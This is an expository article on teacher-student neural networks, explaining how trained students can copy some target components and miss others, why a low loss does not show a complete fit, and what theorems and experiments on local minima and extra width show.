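# Copied and missing features in trained networks, and what a low loss can show

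## What it means for a network to fit every part of a target

Training adjusts a neural network to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A low loss means that the outputs are close on average, but it does not directly show how the network computes them. When the target function is a sum of several parts, a network may use several internal units for one part and none for another, and its loss may still be low. Which parts get several units and which get none can change when the same training procedure starts from different random numbers. Small networks are convenient for studying this because researchers can choose the parts of the target in advance and then look for each one in the trained network.

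### Networks, loss and seeds

The simplest network with internal units has one hidden layer. Numbers enter, each hidden unit computes one number from them, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' numbers. A hidden unit works in two steps. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, and then it passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. One widely used curve, which Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain for beginners, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU: it leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative sum with zero. In symbols, a network with m hidden units computes

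f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + a_2 σ(w_2·x) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x).

Here x is the list of inputs, σ is the activation function, w_i holds the incoming weights of unit i, and a_i is its outgoing weight. The dot in w_i·x stands for the multiply-and-add step. Many networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each sum, but the formulas below omit it. We can picture w_i as a direction in the space of inputs, because unit i responds only to how far an input lies along it.

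A hidden feature is what a hidden unit, or a group of units acting together, computes from the input. Nobody chooses these features beforehand. Donner and colleagues point out that a network finds patterns in its data and that people later recognise some of them as features.

The squared loss is the average, over all examples, of the squared difference between the network's output and the desired output, or label. Gradient descent lowers this loss in repeated steps. At each step, the computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. *Growing Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this procedure often finds good solutions but is not guaranteed to find the global minimum, the setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. It can also stop at a local minimum, a setting that no small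 change improves although a better one exists elsewhere.

Gradient descent starts from weights that a program chooses at random. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices, so reusing it gives the same starting weights. Experiments differ in what the seed controls. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data in one group of experiments, and only the starting weights in the others. Two runs with the same architecture, target and training procedure can still end at different weights if their seeds differ.

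### The teacher-student set-up

With photographs or text, nobody knows all the parts of the ideal function, so nobody can check whether a trained network has learned each one. The parts are known in a teacher-student set-up, where a fixed network, the teacher, generates the labels and a second network, the student, trains to match them. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) uses a teacher with random weights to create a problem whose difficulty can be tuned. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so at least one perfect solution is known in advance, in which the student's weights equal the teacher's. The student's size therefore cannot explain a failure to match the teacher.

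A fuller version of the set-up appears in the work of Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*. Their teachers have between 2 and 16 hidden units. For each teacher they take 10,000 random input points, label them with the teacher's outputs, and train 50 students that differ only in their seed. A student with more hidden units than its teacher is overparameterised. The researchers count a run as a success when the loss falls below 10⁻¹⁸, and the share of successful seeds estimates how likely training is to reach the global minimum. So strict a threshold makes sense only because the labels contain no noise and an exact match is possible. (Their loss is half the average squared difference. The factor of one half does not affect which weights are best.)

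The target is the function that the student is trained to reproduce. Each hidden unit of the teacher, together with its outgoing weight, is one component of the target.

- A copy is a hidden unit that represents a component another unit already represents.
- A missing component is one that no hidden unit or group of units represents.
- A complete fit is a fit in which every component is represented at least once.

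A network can fit every part of a target and still contain copies. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) builds such students by hand, with an equal number of replicas for each teacher unit. In one case the teacher has two hidden units and the student has ten, so five student units match each teacher unit. One would be enough, and the other four are copies. A student can also have gaps without copies, or both gaps and copies, as in the example below.

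### Reordering and splitting hidden units

Two networks can have very different weights and compute exactly the same function, so a comparison of weights has to account for this before counting copied and missing features. The simplest example is reordering the units. The output is a sum over units, so swapping units 3 and 7, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. Ten distinct units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, all of which compute the same function. A difference between unit 3 of one student and unit 3 of another therefore doesn't show that the students have learned different functions.

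Splitting matters more here. Suppose two units have the same incoming weights w and outgoing weights a_1 and a_2. Their joint contribution is

a_1 σ(w·x) + a_2 σ(w·x) = (a_1 + a_2) σ(w·x),

which is what a single unit with outgoing weight a_1 + a_2 would contribute. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use this identity to shrink a network. Wherever two units share their incoming weights, they merge them and add the outgoing weights; wherever a unit has an outgoing weight of zero, they delete it. They repeat this until all the incoming weights differ and no outgoing weight is zero.

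Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study the same operation in the other direction, which they call neuron splitting. Several daughter units replace one parent. Each daughter inherits the parent's incoming weights, and the parent's outgoing weight is divided among them in proportions that add up to 1. The proportions need not be positive, so an outgoing weight of 1 can become 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. Every choice leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged. If gradient descent had no slope to follow before the split, it has none afterward, which bears on why copies can persist in training.

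The loss is therefore the same whether four units represent a component or only one does. Copies are harmful only because they occupy units that could have represented something else.

For an arbitrary activation function, *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) lists only one further way to add units without changing the network's function, which is to add units that share any set of incoming weights and have outgoing weights that sum to zero, so that they cancel. Some activation functions also allow a unit's weights to change without affecting its contribution. If the activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), the signs of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights can both be reversed. For ReLU, a positive factor can be moved from the incoming weights to the outgoing weights. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) catalogues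 these cases. When counting copies, one has to treat units that differ only by such a sign flip or rescaling as the same unit.

One spare unit is enough to join all the possible orders of the hidden units into a single connected set. For a teacher with two hidden units and a student with three, Şimşek and colleagues count twelve families of student weights that reproduce the teacher. In six of them the extra unit is idle, with an outgoing weight of zero, and in the other six it is a copy of another unit. A continuous path connects any two families, and the loss stays constant along it. The idle unit's incoming weights don't affect the output, so they can change freely until they match those of a working unit. The working unit's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the idle unit, with the sum of the two outgoing weights held constant, until the two units have exchanged roles.

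### A target with ten components

A constructed example makes the accounting concrete. The target is

f*(x) = h(v_1·x) + (1/2) h(v_2·x) + (1/3) h(v_3·x) + … + (1/10) h(v_10·x), with h(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

The ten directions v_j are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the directions are orthonormal, the ten quantities v_j·x are too.

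The curve h makes the arithmetic easy because it is the third normalised Hermite polynomial. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) states the defining property of these polynomials, which is that under a standard Gaussian each has an average square of 1 and any two different ones have an average product of 0. The averages of z², z⁴ and z⁶ are 1, 3 and 15, so the average of h(z)² is (15 − 6·3 + 9·1)/6 = 1, and the average of h(z) is 0 by symmetry. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives the extension to several independent Gaussian coordinates, which implies that h(v_1·x) and h(v_2·x), and every other such pair, are uncorrelated.

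The variances of uncorrelated components add. Component j has coefficient 1/j and contributes 1/j² to the total variance, which is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.550. So if a student reproduces some components exactly and lacks the others, its squared loss is the sum of 1/j² over the components it lacks.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar target in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Their target is also a sum over orthonormal directions with Gaussian inputs, and its coefficients may shrink as a power of j. In their analysis too, each component that the student recovers lowers the loss by an amount proportional to its squared coefficient. Their theorems assume an even activation function, one with σ(−z) = σ(z), so they do not apply to the cubic h, which is odd. The example shares only their way of adding up the loss.

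Two example students each have ten hidden units, as many as the target has components, and use h as their activation function. They were constructed for illustration rather than trained, and whether gradient descent would stop at either configuration is a separate question.

Seed A has four units on v_1, with outgoing weights that sum to 1, and one unit on each of v_2 to v_7, with the correct outgoing weights. Three of the units on v_1 are copies, and components 8, 9 and 10 are missing. The loss is 1/64 + 1/81 + 1/100, or about 0.038, about 2.5% of the variance.

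Seed B's ten units cover seven components (1 to 6 and 8), so it also has three copies. It is missing components 7, 9 and 10. Its loss is about 0.043, so about 2.8% of the variance is unexplained.

| Component | Contribution to variance | Share of total | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 64.5% | present, four units | present |
| 2 | 0.2500 | 16.1% | present | present |
| 3 | 0.1111 | 7.2% | present | present |
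| 4 | 0.0625 | 4.0% | present | present |
| 5 | 0.0400 | 2.6% | present | present |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 1.8% | present | present |
| 7 | 0.0204 | 1.3% | present | missing |
| 8 | 0.0156 | 1.0% | missing | present |
| 9 | 0.0123 | 0.8% | missing | missing |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.6% | missing | missing |

Both students lack three of the ten components, yet both explain more than 97% of the variance because the missing components are small. Each student had enough units to fit all ten, since its three copies could have fit the missing components instead. The two losses alone would not show that anything is missing, let alone that one student has component 7 and the other component 8. A student with all ten components but with every outgoing weight about 16% too small would have the same loss as Seed A. Its fit would be complete in the sense defined above, and it would need only a correction of the outgoing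 weights, whereas correcting Seed A would require moving whole units to new directions.

### Outputs, components and feature bases

When a loss is low, it is easy to confuse three questions. One is whether the network's outputs match the target's. The loss measures this directly, but only as an average over the inputs it includes. XOR, for example, equals 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, so there are only four possible input pairs to fit. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions. These fall into two families that both solve the task but compute different functions. Even a perfect match on the training inputs may therefore not determine what the network computes on other inputs.

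Whether a student contains every component has a definite answer only relative to a list of components, which the teacher provides. Seeds A and B come close to matching the teacher's outputs but are missing some of its components. For certain activation functions, Şimşek and colleagues proved that a student with exactly zero loss must contain every teacher unit, but the cubic h does not meet the conditions of their proof.

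There remains the question whether two seeds use the same feature basis, that is, the same set of hidden features to express their function. They need not, even when both fits are complete and exact. In the ten-component example, let u(θ) be the direction of length 1 that lies at angle θ from v_1 in the plane of v_1 and v_2. Then, for every input,

h(v_1·x) = (√3/2) [h(u(30°)·x) + h(u(−30°)·x)] − (1/2) [h(u(60°)·x) + h(u(−60°)·x)].

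Four units that point 30 and 60 degrees to either side of v_1 thus reproduce the first component exactly, and the same four units with different outgoing weights also reproduce the second. Adding one unit on each of v_3 to v_10 gives a twelve-unit student with zero loss and a complete fit, even though no unit lies on v_1 or v_2. Anyone who searched this student one unit at a time would wrongly report two missing components. The definition of a missing component therefore refers to groups of units as well as single units.

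The effect extends beyond the cubic. Theiss and colleagues compare hidden layers by tabulating how similar the hidden units' responses are for each pair of inputs. Wider ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables. All the variation they study comes from adding features that have no net effect on the output, duplicating features, and rescaling features. A network with more spare units has more room for such changes.

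A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, trained to rebuild another model's activations from a few active hidden units at a time. Researchers use its hidden units as a list of the other model's features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds. With 512 hidden units, 91.8% of the features in one had a match in the other, but with 32,768 hidden units, only 54.5% did. The unmatched features might be real components that one run found and the other missed, or they might be the same content in a different basis. These percentages can't distinguish between the two explanations, because there is no teacher to supply the true components. Seeds A and B do have a teacher with known components, so we can tell that the two students differ in content, since one has component 7 and the other has component 8.

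Researchers who study copied and missing features rarely argue with one another directly, but their results support three views of what a low loss shows. The first is that a sufficiently wide network that reaches zero loss must contain every component of its target, even if it also contains extra copies. The second is that training often stops before that point, with some components copied and others missing, so a low but nonzero loss doesn't show whether the network has every component. The third is that some tasks require only a subset of the available components, so networks trained from two different seeds can both give correct outputs using different subsets, and a missing component need not be a fault.

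## The view that a wide network with zero loss has every component

This view is supported by a theorem about students whose loss is exactly zero, together with evidence on whether training reaches zero loss. A student with only as many units as its teacher often stops at a local minimum, but in small ReLU networks, adding one or two units prevents many of these failures.

### The zero-loss theorem

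Şimşek and colleagues proved the theorem for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. They assume the following:

- No network with fewer hidden units computes the teacher's function, and no other network of the same size does so either, apart from reorderings of the teacher's units.
- The loss averages over the whole input space. Zero loss then means that student and teacher agree on every possible input, not only on a finite training set.
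- The activation function has derivatives of every order. At zero, its value is not zero, and infinitely many of its even-order derivatives and infinitely many of its odd-order derivatives are not zero either.

A wider student with zero loss must then have, for each teacher unit, at least one unit with the same incoming weights. The outgoing weights of these matching units add up to the teacher unit's outgoing weight. Any other student units are idle or cancel one another. The student may therefore contain copies and idle units, but it has no missing components.

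The proof shows that units with different incoming weights cannot imitate one another exactly. Subtract the teacher from the student and merge all units that share their incoming weights. If the student does not have the required form, some units remain, and their weighted sum must be constant over all inputs. Now consider only the inputs on one line through the origin, x = αt, where t is a fixed direction and α is a number that varies. On this line, unit j computes σ(β_j α), where β_j = w_j·t. Şimşek and colleagues show that one can always choose t so that the numbers β_j all differ. The remaining units must then satisfy

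A_1 σ(β_1 α) + A_2 σ(β_2 α) + … + A_M σ(β_M α) = constant, for every α,

where A_j is the merged outgoing weight of unit j. Differentiating n times at α = 0 removes the constant and leaves

σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) · (A_1 β_1ⁿ + A_2 β_2ⁿ + … + A_M β_Mⁿ) = 0.

Whenever the nth derivative of σ at zero is not zero, the sum in brackets must be zero. Suppose two units remain, with β_1 = 2 and β_2 = 1. The equation requires A_2 = −1,024 A_1 for n = 10 and A_2 = −2,048 A_1 for n = 11, so A_1 and A_2 must both be zero. With more units, the term with the largest β in absolute value eventually outgrows all the others combined, so its coefficient must be zero, and the same argument then applies to the next largest. If two values are opposite, such as 2 and −2, their powers grow equally fast in absolute value. Even orders then give A_1 + A_2 = 0 and odd orders give A_1 − A_2 = 0, which is why the theorem needs infinitely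 many nonzero derivatives of both even and odd order.

The cubic h in the ten-component example fails this condition. Only its first and third derivatives at zero are nonzero, so the argument gives two equations on each line instead of infinitely many. With so few equations, four units at other angles can replace the unit on v_1.

Several common activation functions also fail the condition, but less severely. For the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sum σ(z) + σ(−z) equals 1. Two units with opposite incoming weights can therefore produce a constant, and another such pair can cancel it. The hyperbolic tangent and softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), have similar mirror-image identities. Şimşek and colleagues show that these identities are the only additional source of cancellation for the three functions. The theorem holds for them once the list of permitted forms includes the mirror images, so a student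 unit's incoming weights may be the negative of a teacher unit's.

To check the theorem on trained networks, they used the sum of a softplus and a sigmoid as the activation function, which meets the theorem's condition. The teacher had four hidden units, and each of the 50 students had ten. All 50 students reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 hidden units either matched a teacher unit or belonged to a group that cancelled out. Among the units in these groups, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero and 54 belonged to cancelling pairs. The training set contained only 1,681 points on a two-dimensional grid, so in this case the predicted form appeared even without inputs from the whole space.

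### The same result for ReLU

The theorem does not cover ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved a ReLU counterpart for a more restricted problem, which most of the training evidence below also uses. The teacher has k ReLU units with orthonormal incoming weights v_1 to v_k, the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and every outgoing weight in both networks equals 1. At zero loss, each student unit's weight vector must be a non-negative multiple of one teacher vector, and the multiples for each teacher vector must add up to 1. For example, a three-unit student of a two-unit teacher could have the weights v_1, 0.3v_2 and 0.7v_2.

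The function ReLU(w·x) bends where w·x = 0 and is linear elsewhere. Because all outgoing weights are positive, bends cannot cancel, so a student with zero loss can bend only where the teacher does. Every student unit must therefore point along some v_i or directly against it. A unit that points backward computes ReLU(−z), which equals ReLU(z) − z, so it bends in the right place but adds an unwanted linear term, −z. The teacher vectors are perpendicular, so the unwanted terms from different components cannot cancel. Zero loss therefore rules out backward units. At a loss above zero, however, other units can partly compensate for a backward unit, and training can get stuck.

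### Traps made by misdirected units

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, had already proved that this problem has local minima with a loss above zero when student and teacher both have between 6 and 20 units. They ran gradient descent until the slope of the loss was almost zero, and kept the points where the loss was still well above zero and curved upward in every direction. They then used a bound on how quickly the curvature can change to prove that a true local minimum lay very close to each of these points. They did the critical checks by computer with guaranteed precision, so rounding errors could not invalidate the proof.

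They also measured how often training stops at such local minima, using 1,000 random starts for each size. This happened in 0.3% of runs with 6 units in each network, 34.6% with 10, 89.7% with 17 and 94% with 20. A student with exactly enough units to match its teacher may therefore rarely match it.

The smallest trap has six student units and six teacher units. Five student units each point close to a different one of v_2 through v_6. The sixth points about 140 degrees away from v_1, the direction that still lacks a unit. It has a component of −0.60 along v_1 and 0.22 along each of the other five directions. The other five student units each lean toward v_1, with a component of 0.31 along it.

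We can see the effect of this leaning by writing ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. Reversing a unit's direction changes the sign of z/2 but not of |z|/2, so the misdirected unit supplies roughly the right |z| part for v_1 and a linear part with the wrong sign. A network's linear part depends only on the sum of its weight vectors. For the teacher, that sum has a component of 1 along every v_i. For the trapped student, it is −0.60 + 5 × 0.31, or about 0.94, along v_1 and about 1.01 along each of the others. The leaning of the other five units therefore nearly cancels the error in the linear part, although it introduces smaller errors elsewhere.

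The loss at this point is 0.025, which means an average squared error of 0.050, or about 2.5% of the variance of the teacher's output. No two student units share a direction, so the student contains no copies. It fails instead because one unit points in the wrong direction.

### Families of local minima

*Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2021) uses the symmetry of the problem to study families of these local minima and estimate their losses. *Sharp Description of Local Minima in the Loss Landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) connects such families with the course of training through a description that does not depend on the number of inputs.

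Their method replaces the individual weights with overlaps, which are dot products between weight vectors. The matrix Q holds the overlaps between student units, and R holds those between student units and teacher units. Overlaps are sufficient because the inputs are Gaussian. For two ReLU units with weight vectors u and v at an angle θ, the average product of their outputs is

I(u, v) = |u| |v| [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π.

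The lengths and the angle follow from the overlaps. The loss is half the average squared difference between the networks' outputs. Multiplying out the square gives a sum of such averages:

loss = ½ Σ I(w_i, w_j) − Σ I(w_i, v_m) + ½ Σ I(v_m, v_n),

where each sum runs over all pairs of the units named. The rates at which Q and R change during training also depend only on the overlaps. With 17 units in each network, Q and R contain 442 distinct numbers, however many inputs there are.

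At a local minimum these rates must be zero. For R, this means that for every student unit i and every teacher direction v_n,

average of (student output − teacher output) × (v_n·x) × (1 if w_i·x > 0, otherwise 0) = 0.

In other words, on the inputs that activate unit i, the remaining error would not push the unit toward or away from any teacher direction. A similar set of equations applies to Q. Saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction, also satisfy the equations, so Huang and colleagues had to examine stability separately.

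To find solutions, Huang and colleagues looked at where training had stopped and saw that the student units formed two groups. The k_1 units in one group are anti-aligned, meaning that their overlap with the teacher unit they pair with is negative, and the rest are aligned. If all the units within a group have the same pattern of overlaps, a student as wide as its teacher can be described by 11 unknowns, which 11 equations determine. The researchers solved these equations numerically for different values of k_1, and the losses of the solutions closely matched the final losses of 10,000 simulated runs. Those final losses formed separate clusters, one for each number of anti-aligned units. Since the two-group pattern came from inspecting trained students, the match does not rule out other kinds of minima.

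They explain the traps by the same kind of compensation as in the six-unit example. The aligned units change their directions and lengths until they offset the error from the anti-aligned ones, and then nothing pushes the anti-aligned units to turn around. The clusters still appeared when they used random teachers with 196, 392 or 784 inputs, although the teachers' weight vectors were only approximately perpendicular and the losses within each cluster were more spread out.

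Anti-aligned units also appeared with leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. A few runs with the error function, an S-shaped activation function, produced no anti-aligned units, although they reached local minima of another kind. The explanation of why ReLU students get trapped may therefore not apply to smooth activation functions, for which Şimşek and colleagues proved the zero-loss theorem.

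### How extra width removes traps

Şimşek and colleagues offer a general reason why width should help. If a network smaller than the teacher is at a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero, splitting its units gives a wide student that is also at a stationary point. They counted the families of such stationary points and compared them with the families of perfect solutions. The stationary families are far more numerous when the teacher is large and the student has only a few extra units, but the families of perfect solutions outnumber them when the student has many. In an experiment with a teacher of four sigmoid units, students with five units often failed to reach a global minimum, whereas students with 45 units succeeded from all 50 starts. The count explains a trend but does not predict a success rate, because it does not measure how many random starts lead to each family.

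Safran, Yehudai and Shamir studied how adding one unit affects a student network stuck at a local minimum. They split one of the student's units in two, replacing its weight vector w with αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1, so that the two new units can turn in different directions. They proved that for at least one choice of unit, this split turns the local minimum into a saddle point, from which training can continue downhill. But a perfect solution remains perfect no matter how one splits its units.

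Their proof requires that the student has no more units than the teacher before the split, and that the lengths of its weight vectors sum to at most the number of teacher units. They could not show that every local minimum meets the second requirement. In experiments with 6 to 100 units and at least 500 runs for each size, every local minimum they found met it, and splitting any of its units would have produced a saddle.

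Huang and colleagues tested the same mechanism by making small random changes to a trapped student's weights and letting training continue. The student returned to the trap when it had no extra units, but moved away when an inactive unit had been added. A numerical search for paths between minima also suggested that barriers between traps largely disappear in wider students.

Their main results on width come from a 17-unit teacher and 10,000 random starts for each student size:

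| Anti-aligned units at the end of training | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one extra unit eliminates the traps that have a single anti-aligned unit, and adding a second leaves almost no traps. The rows account for only 81% of the 18-unit students. These students can also stop with five or six anti-aligned units, and in a separate count 5.62% of them had not reached a minimum.

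The exact success rates are uncertain, because Huang and colleagues report other figures for what appears to be the same experiment. In a comparison of training methods, again with 10,000 starts, gradient descent reached the global minimum in 13.25% of runs with 17 units, 64.18% with 18 and 77.50% with 19. The separate count gives 57.50% for 18 units. Chance cannot explain these gaps, since the standard error for 10,000 runs is at most half a percentage point. Different training times or loss thresholds for success could be responsible, but the paper gives no reason. Huang and colleagues also write that nearly all runs with one extra unit reached zero loss, which none of their figures for 18 units supports.

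Extra width helps a lot in all the counts, but they differ on whether two extra units are enough. Two other results support the higher figure for 19 units. When Huang and colleagues trained the outgoing weights along with the incoming ones, 99.48% of the 19-unit students reached the global minimum. In 1,000 runs for each combination of sizes up to 20 units, Safran and Shamir found no local minima in students with two or more extra units. With a 17-unit teacher and one extra unit in the student, 20.9% of Safran and Shamir's runs ended in a trap, compared with 36.88% in the separate count by Huang and colleagues.

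Extra units help only if training can shrink them or let several of them share a component. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept every student weight vector at the same fixed length as the teacher's. The best 19-unit students had a loss of about 0.355, even though 17 of their units matched all 17 teacher directions. The two spare units could not shrink to zero, and any contribution they made was an error. Under such a constraint, a high loss therefore does not show that a student is missing a component.

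### Traps that survive, and losses that are not exactly zero

The argument from splitting covers only traps that a wider student inherits from a narrower one. Safran and colleagues noted that wider students might also have new local minima, and Huang and colleagues found some. With one extra unit, traps with two or more anti-aligned units remain stable. The extra unit is active in these traps, so adding an idle unit to a narrower student's trap would not produce them.

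The smallest trap that Safran and Shamir found in a student with a spare unit illustrates this. The teacher had eight units and the student nine, and one run in 1,000 stopped there. Seven student units align with v_1 through v_7, and each also has a component of 0.23 along v_8. The other two units were available to represent v_8, but both point against it, with components of −0.19 and −0.49 along it. These two units point about 40 degrees apart, so neither is a copy of the other.

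The extra width a student needs also depends on the size of its teacher. When Huang and colleagues gave the student exactly one extra unit, the share of runs that ended in a local minimum rose from 0.07% for an 8-unit teacher to 51.46% for a 19-unit teacher. The experiments with two extra units stop at students of about 20 units, so they do not show that two would be enough for a teacher with hundreds of units. The view is therefore most persuasive for students much wider than their teachers, where both the counts of families and the small experiments suggest that training succeeds reliably.

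Even then, the theorem applies only to a loss of exactly zero, which gradient descent approaches but need not reach. Extra width can make the final stage of training harder to analyse. When student and teacher are equally wide, Safran and colleagues proved that the loss is bowl-shaped around each perfect solution, so gradient descent with small steps converges if it starts close enough. They also proved that adding even one unit to the student removes this shape, along with a weaker condition often used to prove fast convergence. Training may still succeed, as the experiments show, but the standard guarantees no longer apply.

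The proof of the zero-loss theorem also does not extend directly to a small positive loss. It relies on comparing derivatives of every order, and two functions can have nearly equal outputs while their high-order derivatives differ greatly. Ruling out a missing component at a small positive loss therefore requires a different argument.

In Safran and Shamir's ReLU experiments, no run stopped with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so students near a perfect solution were easy to distinguish from trapped ones. But every teacher unit in those experiments had the same weight. When some components are much smaller than others, as in the ten-component example, the gap in loss between a complete and an incomplete fit can be far narrower.

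## The view that training often stops with copies and gaps

A student can have enough units for every component and still finish training with some components missing. Safran and Shamir, and also Huang and colleagues, studied traps that arise when the teacher's units are perpendicular and equally weighted. Sandbrink and colleagues varied the teacher instead, and found that the arrangement of its units strongly affects how often training succeeds. In some of their failed training runs, the student has a copied component as well as a missing one. In others, a unit has drifted to where it can no longer fit anything.

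### Three kinds of teacher

Sandbrink and colleagues give each hidden unit a bias, which lets the bend of a ReLU unit lie away from the origin. Their students here have exactly as many units as their teachers, which are of three kinds:

- In a maximally dissimilar teacher, the incoming weights point in directions that differ as much as possible. Half of the outgoing weights are +1 and half are −1.
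- In a standard teacher, the usual choice in theoretical work, the incoming and outgoing weights are random and the biases are zero.
- In a minimally dissimilar teacher, all the incoming weights lie within 22.5 degrees of one direction. The outgoing weights are all +1, and the biases are evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5.

The researchers started 1,500 runs for each kind of teacher in each setting. The table gives the share of completed ReLU runs that reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁸.

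| Teacher units | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 71.7% | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 64.8% | 48.3% | 31.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 50.5% | 27.1% | 7.6% |
| 16 | 2 | 3.0% | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 80.5% | 73.8% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 82.1% | 78.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 72.5% | 63.0% | 48.0% |

Maximally dissimilar teachers are the easiest to match in every row except the one for 16 units. That row is weak evidence, because only about a fifth of its runs finished within the time limit and the researchers left out the rest. A third of the runs with 16 inputs are also missing, so the drop in the last row may not be real. The other rates appear stable, because a second, independent set of runs with four units and two inputs gave rates within half a percentage point of the first.

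The order was broadly the same for two smooth activation functions, softplus and the hyperbolic tangent, but the rates differed. With eight teacher units and two inputs, softplus students matched maximally dissimilar teachers in 33.9% of runs and minimally dissimilar teachers in none of 1,500 runs.

### Units pushed outside the data

A ReLU unit with bias b bends where w·x + b = 0, at a distance of −b/|w| from the origin along w. Training can move this bend past every input in a finite training set. Sandbrink and colleagues call such a unit out of bounds. It is either dead, with an output of zero on every training input, or always on, so that it computes a linear function of the training inputs.

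A student as wide as its teacher needs all its bends inside the data to match the teacher's. A single out-of-bounds unit therefore leaves at least one of the teacher's bends unmatched, so the student has a gap even if it contains no copies.

A dead unit cannot recover, because a small change to its weights changes none of its outputs. An always-on unit still has a gradient, but following it may move the bend farther away. Let ε be the student's output minus the label on each training input, and let R be the distance from the origin to the edge of the data. When the bend of an always-on unit lies at the edge, it moves back into the data only if

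a × [average of ε − R × average of ε(w·x)/|w|] > 0,

where a is the unit's outgoing weight. Reversing the sign of a reverses the direction in which the bend moves. A unit can thus be stuck because its outgoing weight has the wrong sign, even when a unit with the same incoming weights and the opposite sign would return.

The case of one teacher unit and one student unit shows how a bend reaches the edge of the data. Sandbrink and colleagues first analysed an idealised version with unlimited Gaussian data and an outgoing weight that always takes its best value. It has no local minima other than the global one, but if the student starts at a large angle to the teacher, its bend travels far from the origin before it returns. With a finite training set and ordinary training, the bend can pass the last data point on the way out and never come back. Success in this setting depended strongly on the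 starting angle, and every student whose outgoing weight started with the wrong sign failed.

### Two units on one component

With two units in each network, Sandbrink and colleagues found the smallest example of a copy and a gap together. They again assumed unlimited Gaussian data and outgoing weights that always take their best values, and they left out the biases. For given incoming weights, finding the best outgoing weights is an ordinary least-squares problem. The loss that remains is

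loss = ½ a*ᵀ [K_TT − K_TS K_SS⁻¹ K_TSᵀ] a*.

Here a* holds the teacher's outgoing weights. Each K is a table of average products between unit outputs: K_TT for pairs of teacher units, K_SS for pairs of student units, and K_TS for pairs with one of each. The expression in brackets is the part of the teacher's output that no weighted sum of the two student units can reproduce. With two inputs, this expression depends only on the directions of the student units, so the researchers could plot the loss for every pair of angles.

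When the teacher's outgoing weights have opposite signs, the plot contains local minima in which both student units align with the same teacher unit and the other teacher unit has no match. Some starting points led to these minima at all 16 tested angles between the teacher units, from 11.25 to 180 degrees, although the region of such starting points shrank as the angle grew. The minima also remained when the biases could change slowly. When the teacher's outgoing weights have the same sign, no starting point led to such a minimum at any tested angle.

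In ordinary training on 10,000 inputs, however, students of same-sign teachers failed often, and slightly more often than students of opposite-sign teachers. Unlike real training, the idealised analysis assumes that the data have no edge and that outgoing weights adjust instantly. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore suspected that the extra failures came from out-of-bounds units.

Results from their larger networks support this explanation. They divided the failures into two groups. In the first, at least one unit was out of bounds. The second consisted of interior minima, where every bend lies inside the data but the loss is still above zero. To separate the effect of signs from that of directions, they also trained students on maximally dissimilar teachers with equal signs and on minimally dissimilar teachers with mixed signs. Both were only slightly easier to match than the original minimally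 dissimilar teachers, so a high success rate requires both varied directions and mixed signs. The type of failure, however, depended on the signs, with equal signs leading to more out-of-bounds units and mixed signs to more interior minima.

Equal signs do not rule out interior minima in wider networks. The six-unit trap that Safran and Shamir found has equal signs throughout, no copies, and no biases that could push its units out of bounds. Sandbrink and colleagues classified failures by the positions of the bends and did not count how many interior minima had two units on one component. Their analysis therefore shows that copies and gaps occur together in the two-unit case, but it does not show how common the combination is in wider students.

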